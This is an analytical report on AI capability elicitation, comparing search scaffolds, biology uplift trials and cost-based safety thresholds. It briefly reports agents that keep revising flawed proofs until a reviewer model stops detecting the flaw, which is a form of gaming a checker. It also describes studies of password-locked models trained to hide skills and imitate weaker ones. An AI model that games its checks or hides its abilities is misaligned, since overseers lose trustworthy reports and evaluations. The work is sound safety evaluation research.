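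ARC Prize announced on 3 February 2026 that Land's system had scored 72.9% on its non-public puzzles. The next best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Land's system cost $38.99 per task, while GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 52.9% for $1.90. Search therefore beat the best models available, but at about twenty times the price of one of them, so the result does not show that search can match them for less money.

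Land ran the same system on a public set and published the details. The 120 puzzles there contain 167 test grids.

| Outcome | Test grids |
|---|---|
| The judges chose a right answer from the candidates | 127 |
| No candidate was right, but a judge combined several into a right answer | 1 |
| A candidate was right, but the judges passed over it | 17 |
| No candidate was right, and neither was the final answer | 22 |

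The candidates included a correct answer for 144 grids, and the judges found it in 88% of those cases. Choosing the most common answers would have solved 120 grids. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges found that the candidates disagreed about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

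They were less successful when a new grid contained something the examples lacked. In one puzzle, coloured "water" flows downwards, and walls appear only in the grid to be solved. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded those candidates as outliers. The judges had the same incomplete information as the candidates, and more attempts would not have added to it.

The results also show that real attempts are far from independent. On one grid, all the models made the same wrong assumption about a colour key, and the system stopped early because they agreed. Changing the format helped produce different ideas. Of the 130 grids where all 29 candidates ran, 15 had a right answer in only one of the three formats. Land also tried having one attempt write hints for the next, but dropped this because the later attempts became too similar.

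Nine days after ARC Prize's announcement, Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, up from 45.1% for the preview version. The new model overtook Land's elaborate scaffold, but Land had submitted that system on 15 December, almost two months earlier. An evaluator who tested only single models during that time would have put the limit at about 54%, even though one person had already reached 73% with models that anyone could buy.

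Google's own mathematics system had a bigger relative gain. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a set of agents, many of them built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that explore several approaches in parallel, write code and search the literature. Other agents review the arguments and send them back for correction. In May 2026 the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers couldn't see them.

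The two scores don't isolate the value of the reviewers, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold with a cap on tokens, while the larger system had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token cap. If Gemini had the same 19% chance on every problem, three attempts and a perfect checker would be enough to reach 47%. The problems surely aren't equally hard, and the system solved three that no previously tested AI had solved, so it probably did more than repeat Gemini's attempts. Testing Gemini with the same amount of computation and a simple way of choosing among its answers would settle this, but nobody has published that comparison.

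The reviewers also had a weakness that the formula for *f* leaves out. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument may keep revising it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. *AI co-mathematician* calls this relatively rare, but it means that *f* can rise as the search continues, because the process selects for whatever gets past the checker. A crash detector is much harder to fool this way, since a program either makes the forbidden memory access or doesn't.

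The benchmark's answer key was also unreliable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that in June, after the system's test, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. It revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors in the key can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong or wrong ones to be marked correct, so the 48% may be too high or too low.

### Savings that depend on earlier work

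A checker can also be used before a system is deployed. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, reports a December experiment on a benchmark of banking tasks. The same prompt can cause different failures in different models, so each model received instructions adapted to its weaknesses. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The success rates were measured on tasks not used in this tuning, which guards against instructions that work only on familiar cases.

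The 7% excludes the cost of the developers' time. Suppose that time cost $10,000 and the frontier model costs $1 per task. Each task saves 93 cents, so the developers recover the $10,000 after about 10,750 tasks. A bank might handle that many in a day, but an attacker with one target never would. If somebody publishes the adapted instructions, everyone else can use them without paying to develop them.

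Nambiar also points out that the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides that, while a real bank may not learn for weeks that an agent misunderstood a customer. Where no program can judge the result, developers may have to pay people to judge it. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned model beat frontier models at filtering financial documents for a fraction of the cost. The research team came from the investment firm Bridgewater and worked with Thinking Machines, using its fine-tuning service, so both companies had an interest in the result. The model was trained on labels from experts. An attacker who could hire such experts in a dangerous field would need the model less.

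Some seemingly small, cheap systems rely on larger models. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that, by NVIDIA's own figures, outperformed GPT-5 on three benchmarks at lower cost by directing larger models and other tools. Like the banking configuration that called on a larger model, it would be a poor substitute for a restricted model if it needed that model for the hard parts of a task.

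### Which dangerous tasks are easy to check

The table compares some dangerous tasks by what an attacker could use as a checker.

| Task | What shows that an attempt worked | Main difficulty with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding memory errors in software | A crash or a memory-error detector | Many memory errors are useless for an attack |
| Writing an exploit for a private copy of the target | The exploit gives access | The real target may have other defences |
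| Finding web flaws that expose other users' data | Data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | The checker has to know who is allowed to see what |
| Breaking into a live network | Most steps visibly succeed or fail | Failed steps can alert the defenders |
| Speeding up AI training code | A timed run with the same results | Gains in a small run may vanish in a large one |
| Making a biological weapon | Laboratory work | Each check takes days or weeks, and needs skill and materials |

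Cheap models are therefore most likely to be real substitutes in the first two rows. Their many failures are harmless because the false-acceptance rate is low, and a check takes little more than the computation to run the program. It is still unclear whether *p* is above zero on the flaws that matter. The studies that tested small models on the flaws Mythos found mostly gave them no way to run the code, so they didn't test those models under the conditions where they would have done best.

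On a live network, the number of failures the defenders allow limits an attacker's attempts more than the price of tokens does. If they lock the attacker out after the third failure, the cheap model with *p* = 0.05 has a 14% chance of getting in before the lockout, and the strong model has an 88% chance.

Automatic checking is even less reliable in biology. Software can score thousands of candidate molecules in an afternoon, but the scores are predictions and may often be wrong for unfamiliar molecules. A model can also review another model's laboratory instructions, but this has the same problem as the mathematics reviewers, and there is no proof at the end to check. Only an experiment can reliably show whether a molecule or a set of instructions works. Someone who can run only two experiments has about a 10% chance of success with the cheap model's instructions and a 75% chance with the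 strong model's, whatever the instructions cost. Restricting the strong model could therefore make a large difference in biology even if the cheap one matched its score on a benchmark that allowed many attempts.

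## Biology: high test scores and a laboratory trial

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, which a language model can't do by itself. A model's score on a biology benchmark therefore matters for safety only if it predicts what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. When developers tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, they had almost no evidence about whether scores predicted this.

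### The decisions of 2025 and the tests behind them

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product the company classified as High in biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote that it was taking a precautionary approach, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A few weeks later, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

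According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which the company had not classified as High. A jump in scores therefore doesn't seem to have prompted the change in classification. Either the agent's tools made similar scores more worrying, or OpenAI should have been just as cautious about o3.

Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May. Its evidence included trials of uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than without one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials found considerable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

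Anthropic's 2026 system cards assess help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. The concern about novel weapons is probably mainly about people who already have scientific training, so trials with experts are especially relevant. In one trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, written plans by biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. The trial did not test whether the biologists would have succeeded in a laboratory.

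The most widely cited written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22%, that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, and that such results influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards.

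Open-weight models have also reached expert level on some of these tests. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, human experts scored 33%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 42% for Llama 4 Maverick and 39% for Qwen3-Coder, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If beating experts on this test indicated danger, restricting new closed models would come too late to prevent it. Otherwise, the threshold should not be set at expert level.

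### Novices with a model and the model alone

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use knowledge from the models. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, under one of the same two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

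Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16×" is an odds ratio; the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, which was higher than the experts' score. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The models usually did better without the novices, as the table shows.

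| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

On the first test, novices using the models got only about half the score the models could reach alone. This reverses the usual elicitation gap, because the evaluator got more out of the models than the users did. A benchmark score can therefore be too high an estimate of what an unskilled attacker could do with a model, even when the evaluator has made no special effort to raise it.

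A novice taking a written test could easily avoid part of this loss by pasting in the question and submitting the model's answer unchanged. Many participants tried to verify the answers instead, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring to the model is much less useful in a laboratory, where the user has to describe the situation, notice what matters and then carry out the answer.

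Models also gave no advantage on a long virology task for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Much of the usual benefit may come from finding the right source, in which case someone who already has it would gain less.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

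Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and no help from staff. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

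The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

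Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that access helps at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend, which is fair, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates.

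### What nine completions can rule out

The trial can't rule out that the models helped. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. If access to models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If access had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

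The trial gives good evidence against a very large effect. Experts and professional-level forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would finish, compared with 12% of those without. Four of the 77 people with models finished, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of roughly 1% to 13%. Under the trial's conditions, therefore, mid-2025 models did not enable even a quarter of novices to do this work.

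A modest effect could still matter if many people tried. But a few novices completed these tasks without AI, so only part of that danger would be marginal risk. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many of the people a model had helped.

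### Hands-on skill or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that benchmarks test explicit knowledge, while laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by experience and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to find them less helpful, while those without access increasingly believed that models would have helped.

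The cell culture result fits this explanation poorly. Researchers had expected the task to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that people confuse basic techniques, which a novice can learn in weeks, with expert judgment, which takes years. They point to thousands of students who learn to do such work for competitions. Those students usually have teachers, though, so their progress is a poor guide to how fast a lone attacker would learn.

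The models' own mistakes were another obstacle. SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before the hands-on part, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

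The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overestimate how well everyone else would do, since the people who chose correctly were perhaps more able in other ways too. Of the 29, 17 still failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulties.

This reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores predict how well a model helps novices. Models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices wrong advice about a step that needed no laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this happened because experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may leave out important facts and fail to recognise a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts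 much worse than 2026 models do.

Newer benchmarks come closer to laboratory work but still have some of these limits. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check whether a model's plan for a laboratory procedure would work. Each model gets one fixed request from a scientist. Its developers acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

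### Why the trial may understate the risk

The participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. A determined attacker might put in more effort. But more practice may not have been enough, because people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

The models have also improved. GPT-5 became available to participants only 15 days before the trial ended, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered people. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which seems likely. However, SecureBio also makes the VCT, so it has some stake in whether such tests predict real danger. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

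In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. It is therefore hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the uplift a real novice would get.

The trial provides even less evidence about skilled attackers. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, spot a bad answer and do the bench work, so the obstacles that held the novices back may hardly apply, but an expert also needs less help. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that studies of expert teams are essential but much harder to run, partly because success at novel research is harder to define. Safeguards also have to differ by type of attacker. RAND (2026) expects limits on materials and information to stop some lone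 individuals, whereas well-funded groups can work around them and may respond more to the risk of getting caught.

Trials are also slow. This one took a four-person team more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. But it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used between them still have predictive value. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could strengthen the safeguards on a closed model, but it would be too late to do so for an open-weight model.

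### Where biology differs from cyber work

In cybersecurity, a model in a scaffold can sometimes carry out the whole attack, so an evaluator can measure something close to the harmful act. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into a browser without needing a skilled person to follow its instructions.

Two models with the same VCT score could differ greatly in how much they help a novice. For example, one might respond to a missing detail with a question, and the other with a confident guess. If a cheap model matches a restricted one on written questions, that is therefore only a weak reason to lift the restriction, and equally weak evidence that the cheap model is dangerous. Testing both models with the same kind of user would be more informative, but if completion rates stayed near 6%, a laboratory trial would need far more than 153 people to distinguish two similar models.

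The difference between the two fields could shrink if models control automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to such systems, which would do some of the hands-on work that participants found difficult.

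## Proposals for counting elicitation effort in a threshold

A biology threshold may need trials with people, but a model in a scaffold can attempt many hacking and programming tasks by itself. For those tasks, evaluators can estimate how much a more determined user would raise the score, and researchers have proposed several ways to build that estimate into a threshold. To compare these proposals, suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, and its new model scores 45% with 5 million tokens per task.

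### Safety margins and regular re-tests

The simplest proposal is to act before a model reaches the threshold. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, with advice on elicitation and a suggested safety margin. Evaluators start with basic elicitation, then work on the tasks the model still fails to find out which abilities they could bring out with more elicitation, according to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this within a month.

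The margin covers later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who have stolen the model's parameters. Its proper size is hard to determine. METR tried to estimate it in an experiment with GPT-4, in which its own work on prompts and tools added 8 points. With an 8-point margin, the developer in the example would act at 52%, so the model that scored 45% would not need safeguards. But each of the two scores METR compared was uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the true gain could have been as large as 16 points. With a 16-point margin, the developer would act at 44%, and the same model would need safeguards.

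That 8-point figure also leaves out most of what longer runs can add today. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but all ten models in AISI's later hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million, so a margin measured on one generation of models can be much too small for the next.

A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin, because less can change between tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which Version 3 replaced in February 2026, called for full testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is training computation, adjusted for better training methods. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute. Naver, a South Korean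 company, promised tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and Microsoft promised them at least every six months.

A compute trigger catches a model that has become stronger through training, while a calendar trigger can catch better tools around an unchanged model if testers use them. Neither helps much if somebody releases a far better scaffold the week after a test. Ten of the twelve companies barely tracked such outside changes, including attackers' growing abilities and the falling cost of elicitation.

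### Testing with an attacker's budget

Evaluators can spend what an attacker would spend and see what the model can then do, instead of adding a margin for what attackers might do. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The attacker could use this time to improve the agent or run it for longer, but had no help from experts or a stronger model.

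The test used 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. Spending less than $36 on improving it raised its score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. If a developer had set the threshold at 60%, the agent would have scored below it in the ordinary test but more than 20 points above it after the improvement.

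Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, since the baseline allows one per exercise and the improved figure can include several. Wei and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best setups using the same 36 exercises on which they reported results, which would inflate the result somewhat. The model was well behind the frontier even in 2025. Still, a real attacker can also make several attempts, and the budget was very small.

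Wei and colleagues also looked at targets that an attacker can't reset, such as a login page that locks an account. The attacker has to prepare in advance and then gets one chance. Preparation achieved little for the budget it used, so small budgets helped much less than they did with resettable targets. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the risk for the two kinds of target separately.

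The minimum proposal is for evaluators to increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. Published tests at the time mostly used fixed numbers of attempts, such as 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Checking the method on a hidden skill

A score may stop improving only because the evaluators have run out of good ideas for drawing out the model's ability. To test their methods, they need a model whose true ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the results with the scores the models got when given the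 password.

Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one skill could also recover others, even those locked with a different password. If this holds for dangerous skills, evaluators may not need expert examples of every one.

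The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but still short of its true ability, however many examples it was trained on. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training by reward) often recovered most of the skill, provided the weak examples it started from were good enough. The need for good examples is a concern for models that are better than any human at a task, because nobody can write those examples.

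In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) worked with models trained to hide a skill unless given a password. They made the skill harder to recover by disrupting the model's internal processing when the password was missing. Prompting was still enough to recover it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. An evaluator who calibrates a method on one kind of hidden skill can therefore wrongly trust it to reveal another.

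To calibrate its evaluators, a developer could lock a copy of its new model with a password, so that the copy scores 10% on a benchmark without the password and 50% with it. If evaluators who don't know the password raise the score to 42%, they have recovered 32 of the 40 hidden points, or 80%. If they recover only 20% of those points, nobody should trust them to rule out a capability with the same methods. A good result is weaker evidence of their ability, because a skill that somebody hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one the model has never been asked to show.

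Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning can't show how much a model would gain from tools, scaffolds or a very large training run. Their locked models had about 7 billion parameters. Calibration can therefore expose a poor elicitation method, but it doesn't show how much to raise a score to account for an attacker with a better scaffold and 100 times the tokens.

### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

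In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores separately for weak and strong elicitation. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. The forecast for weak elicitation used 17 models in a simple scaffold with at most 2 million tokens, and the one for strong elicitation also included the best published results.

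On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with weak elicitation (a simple scaffold) and 62% with strong elicitation (the best public scaffold at the time). For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong.

The strong forecast was somewhat too high and the weak one far too low. In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's leaderboard listed about 74% for the same model with the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The gap was about 7 points rather than the predicted 33, although these scaffolds differ from the ones behind the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress because their data came mostly from models that did not reason at length before answering.

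This matters for anyone who uses forecasts to schedule safety tests. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with weak elicitation. A developer that used a simple scaffold and relied on the slower forecast would have expected plenty of time, but that forecast would have been wrong even for its own scaffold.

By the same figures, a safety margin can quickly go out of date. The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been a sensible margin in early 2025, but it was about four times too large for Opus 4.5. Margins may not shrink like this in hacking or biology, since companies train their models especially hard on programming. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart (55% and 66%). Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to how little effort people had spent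 on elicitation for that benchmark, so a small gap between weak and strong elicitation may just reflect a lack of effort.

### A score at a stated cost

All these proposals try to estimate what someone else could get out of a model. A threshold could include that person's budget directly. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, and proposes plotting performance against computation. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic heavy use. Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, wants evaluators to account for attackers who spend as much as an attack is worth to them. Reporting scores over a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues advise, would supply the data.

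In the example, the rule might be that safeguards apply if a model would score at least 60% for a user who spends up to $500 per task. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, so that the evaluators' runs of 5 million tokens cost $5 and the attacker can afford 500 million tokens, 100 times more. The evaluators also measure how fast the score is rising and get a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the projected score is

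45 + 10 × log₁₀(100) = 45 + 20 = 65%.

The projected score is above the threshold, so the developer adds safeguards even though nobody has seen the model score above 45%. The projected score reaches 60% at about 158 million tokens, or $158 per task.

The decision depends on the curve continuing to rise. If it goes flat at 20 million tokens, the model gains only 10 × log₁₀(4), or 6 points, and stays at 51% however much the attacker spends. The evaluators can check for this by running the model past 20 million tokens, which costs a little over $20 per run.

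A fall in token prices can raise the score an attacker can reach on a fixed budget. An attacker with $50 per task can buy 50 million tokens, enough for a projected 55%. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, the same $50 buys 500 million tokens and the projection rises to 65%, even though the model and its score in the original test haven't changed.

| Attacker's budget per task | Tokens it buys | Projected score | Safeguards at 60%? |
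|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 million | 45% | No |
| $50 | 50 million | 55% | No |
| $500 | 500 million | 65% | Yes |
| $500, if the curve goes flat at 20 million tokens | 500 million | 51% | No |
| $50, after a tenfold fall in price | 500 million | 65% | Yes |

The rule also has to state how the attacker may divide the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On average, splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and on Terminal-Bench from 66% to 72%. On FrontierMath, it lowered the scores of three of the newest models. If the attacker has a good way to check answers, evaluators should try several ways of dividing the budget and use the highest score. Otherwise, they should count only the answer the attacker would have picked.

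A stated cost also makes it easier to judge a cheaper model that seems to match a restricted one. Suppose both models score 60%, one at $158 per task and the other at $5,000. They would tie on a test with no cost limit, but only the first crosses the threshold under the $500 limit.

### When to test again

With this kind of threshold, a developer can tell which outside changes require a new decision. Price changes are the easiest to follow and often require no new test, because the developer can put the new price into the old curve. If this model's tokens followed the usual tenfold yearly fall in prices, the attacker with $50 would reach the 60% line after about six months. But part of the historical fall came from newer and cheaper models, so a single model's price may fall more slowly. A developer that reviews its decisions every six months would need a margin of about 5 points for price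 changes alone.

New scaffolds need testing because a better one can change both the starting score and the slope. Repeating the full evaluation for each one would be wasteful. A developer could instead keep a small set of tasks near the limit of the model's ability, run each popular new scaffold on them several times, and repeat the full evaluation only if the gain is clearly larger than the variation between identical runs.

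A newly released open-weight model calls for a different kind of review. These reviews would be frequent, because open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly three to seven months. If an open model reaches 60% at $500, restricting a closed model that has the same score at $500 will do less to stop an attacker with that budget. The closed model may still be far ahead at $5, which many more people could afford. The developer therefore has to compare the two models' scores at every budget in its threat scenarios.

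### Objections

Testers already say they lack the time and money for existing tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that many share a single connection with a cap on its use. Longer runs would make these shortages worse.

The tokens may be affordable. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, five runs on each of its 71 hacking exercises would cost around $3,550. New test material can cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. The limit on access is probably a more serious obstacle than cost, and developers could remove that limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says companies give access voluntarily,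 so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Developers can also reserve most long runs for models near the threshold. A model that scores 10% and gains 2 points per tenfold increase in spending would reach 14% after a hundredfold increase. It would still need a few long runs, because some abilities appear only at large budgets. On AISI's simulated company network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve based on 5-million-token runs would have predicted that none ever would.

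That case also supports a second objection, that extrapolation is unreliable. The evaluators might have estimated the slope from a 3-point gain between 2.5 and 5 million tokens. Projecting this over a hundredfold increase in tokens multiplies any error in the gain by 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, a 3-point gain means about 11 runs that first succeeded between those two budgets, and that count could easily be 8 or 14 by chance. Even if the curve keeps its shape and the runs are independent, the projection of 65% then has a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 77%, and the 60% line is well inside that interval.

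A projection this uncertain is a poor basis for a final decision but good enough to justify a longer test. The evaluators could run the model to 50 million tokens, which costs $50 per run at the example's price. They would then have a tenfold range to estimate the slope from and only one more tenfold step to project. A measured score is also easier to defend. *We need a science of evals* warns that companies may fight expensive decisions in court, where a judge may be reluctant to block a product over a score that no model has achieved.

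Another objection is that elicitation has no natural stopping point, because there is always another prompt or scaffold to try. Wei and colleagues advise continuing until the score stops rising, but that doesn't help with a model that is still improving at the largest budget anyone has tested. The attacker's budget is a better stopping point. If the threat scenario is a criminal with $500 per task, evaluators can stop at $500 per task even if the score is still rising. This settles how much computation to use, but not how sophisticated the scaffold should be. For that, METR's month of work by a small team is a reasonable convention, and calibration on a locked model can show whether the team is good at elicitation.

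A rule that allows for every possible attacker will put nearly every model over the threshold. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, an attacker who can spend 10,000 times more than the evaluators adds 40 points to any score. A model that scored 20% would then reach the 60% threshold, and so would many models that people have used for years without serious harm. To avoid this problem, METR tried not to make its protocol overly conservative.

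The way to avoid this is to set a separate budget for each threat and choose safeguards that suit the attacker. A state may be able to spend 10,000 times more, but it also has skilled people and other tools, so it would gain less from a model that scores 20%. Blocking ordinary users' requests would do little against a state that can steal the model's parameters, but better security might help. For the criminal with $500, the relevant projection is 65%, and limits on who can use the model are more likely to work. Someone still has to set the $500 budget, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to set it lower.
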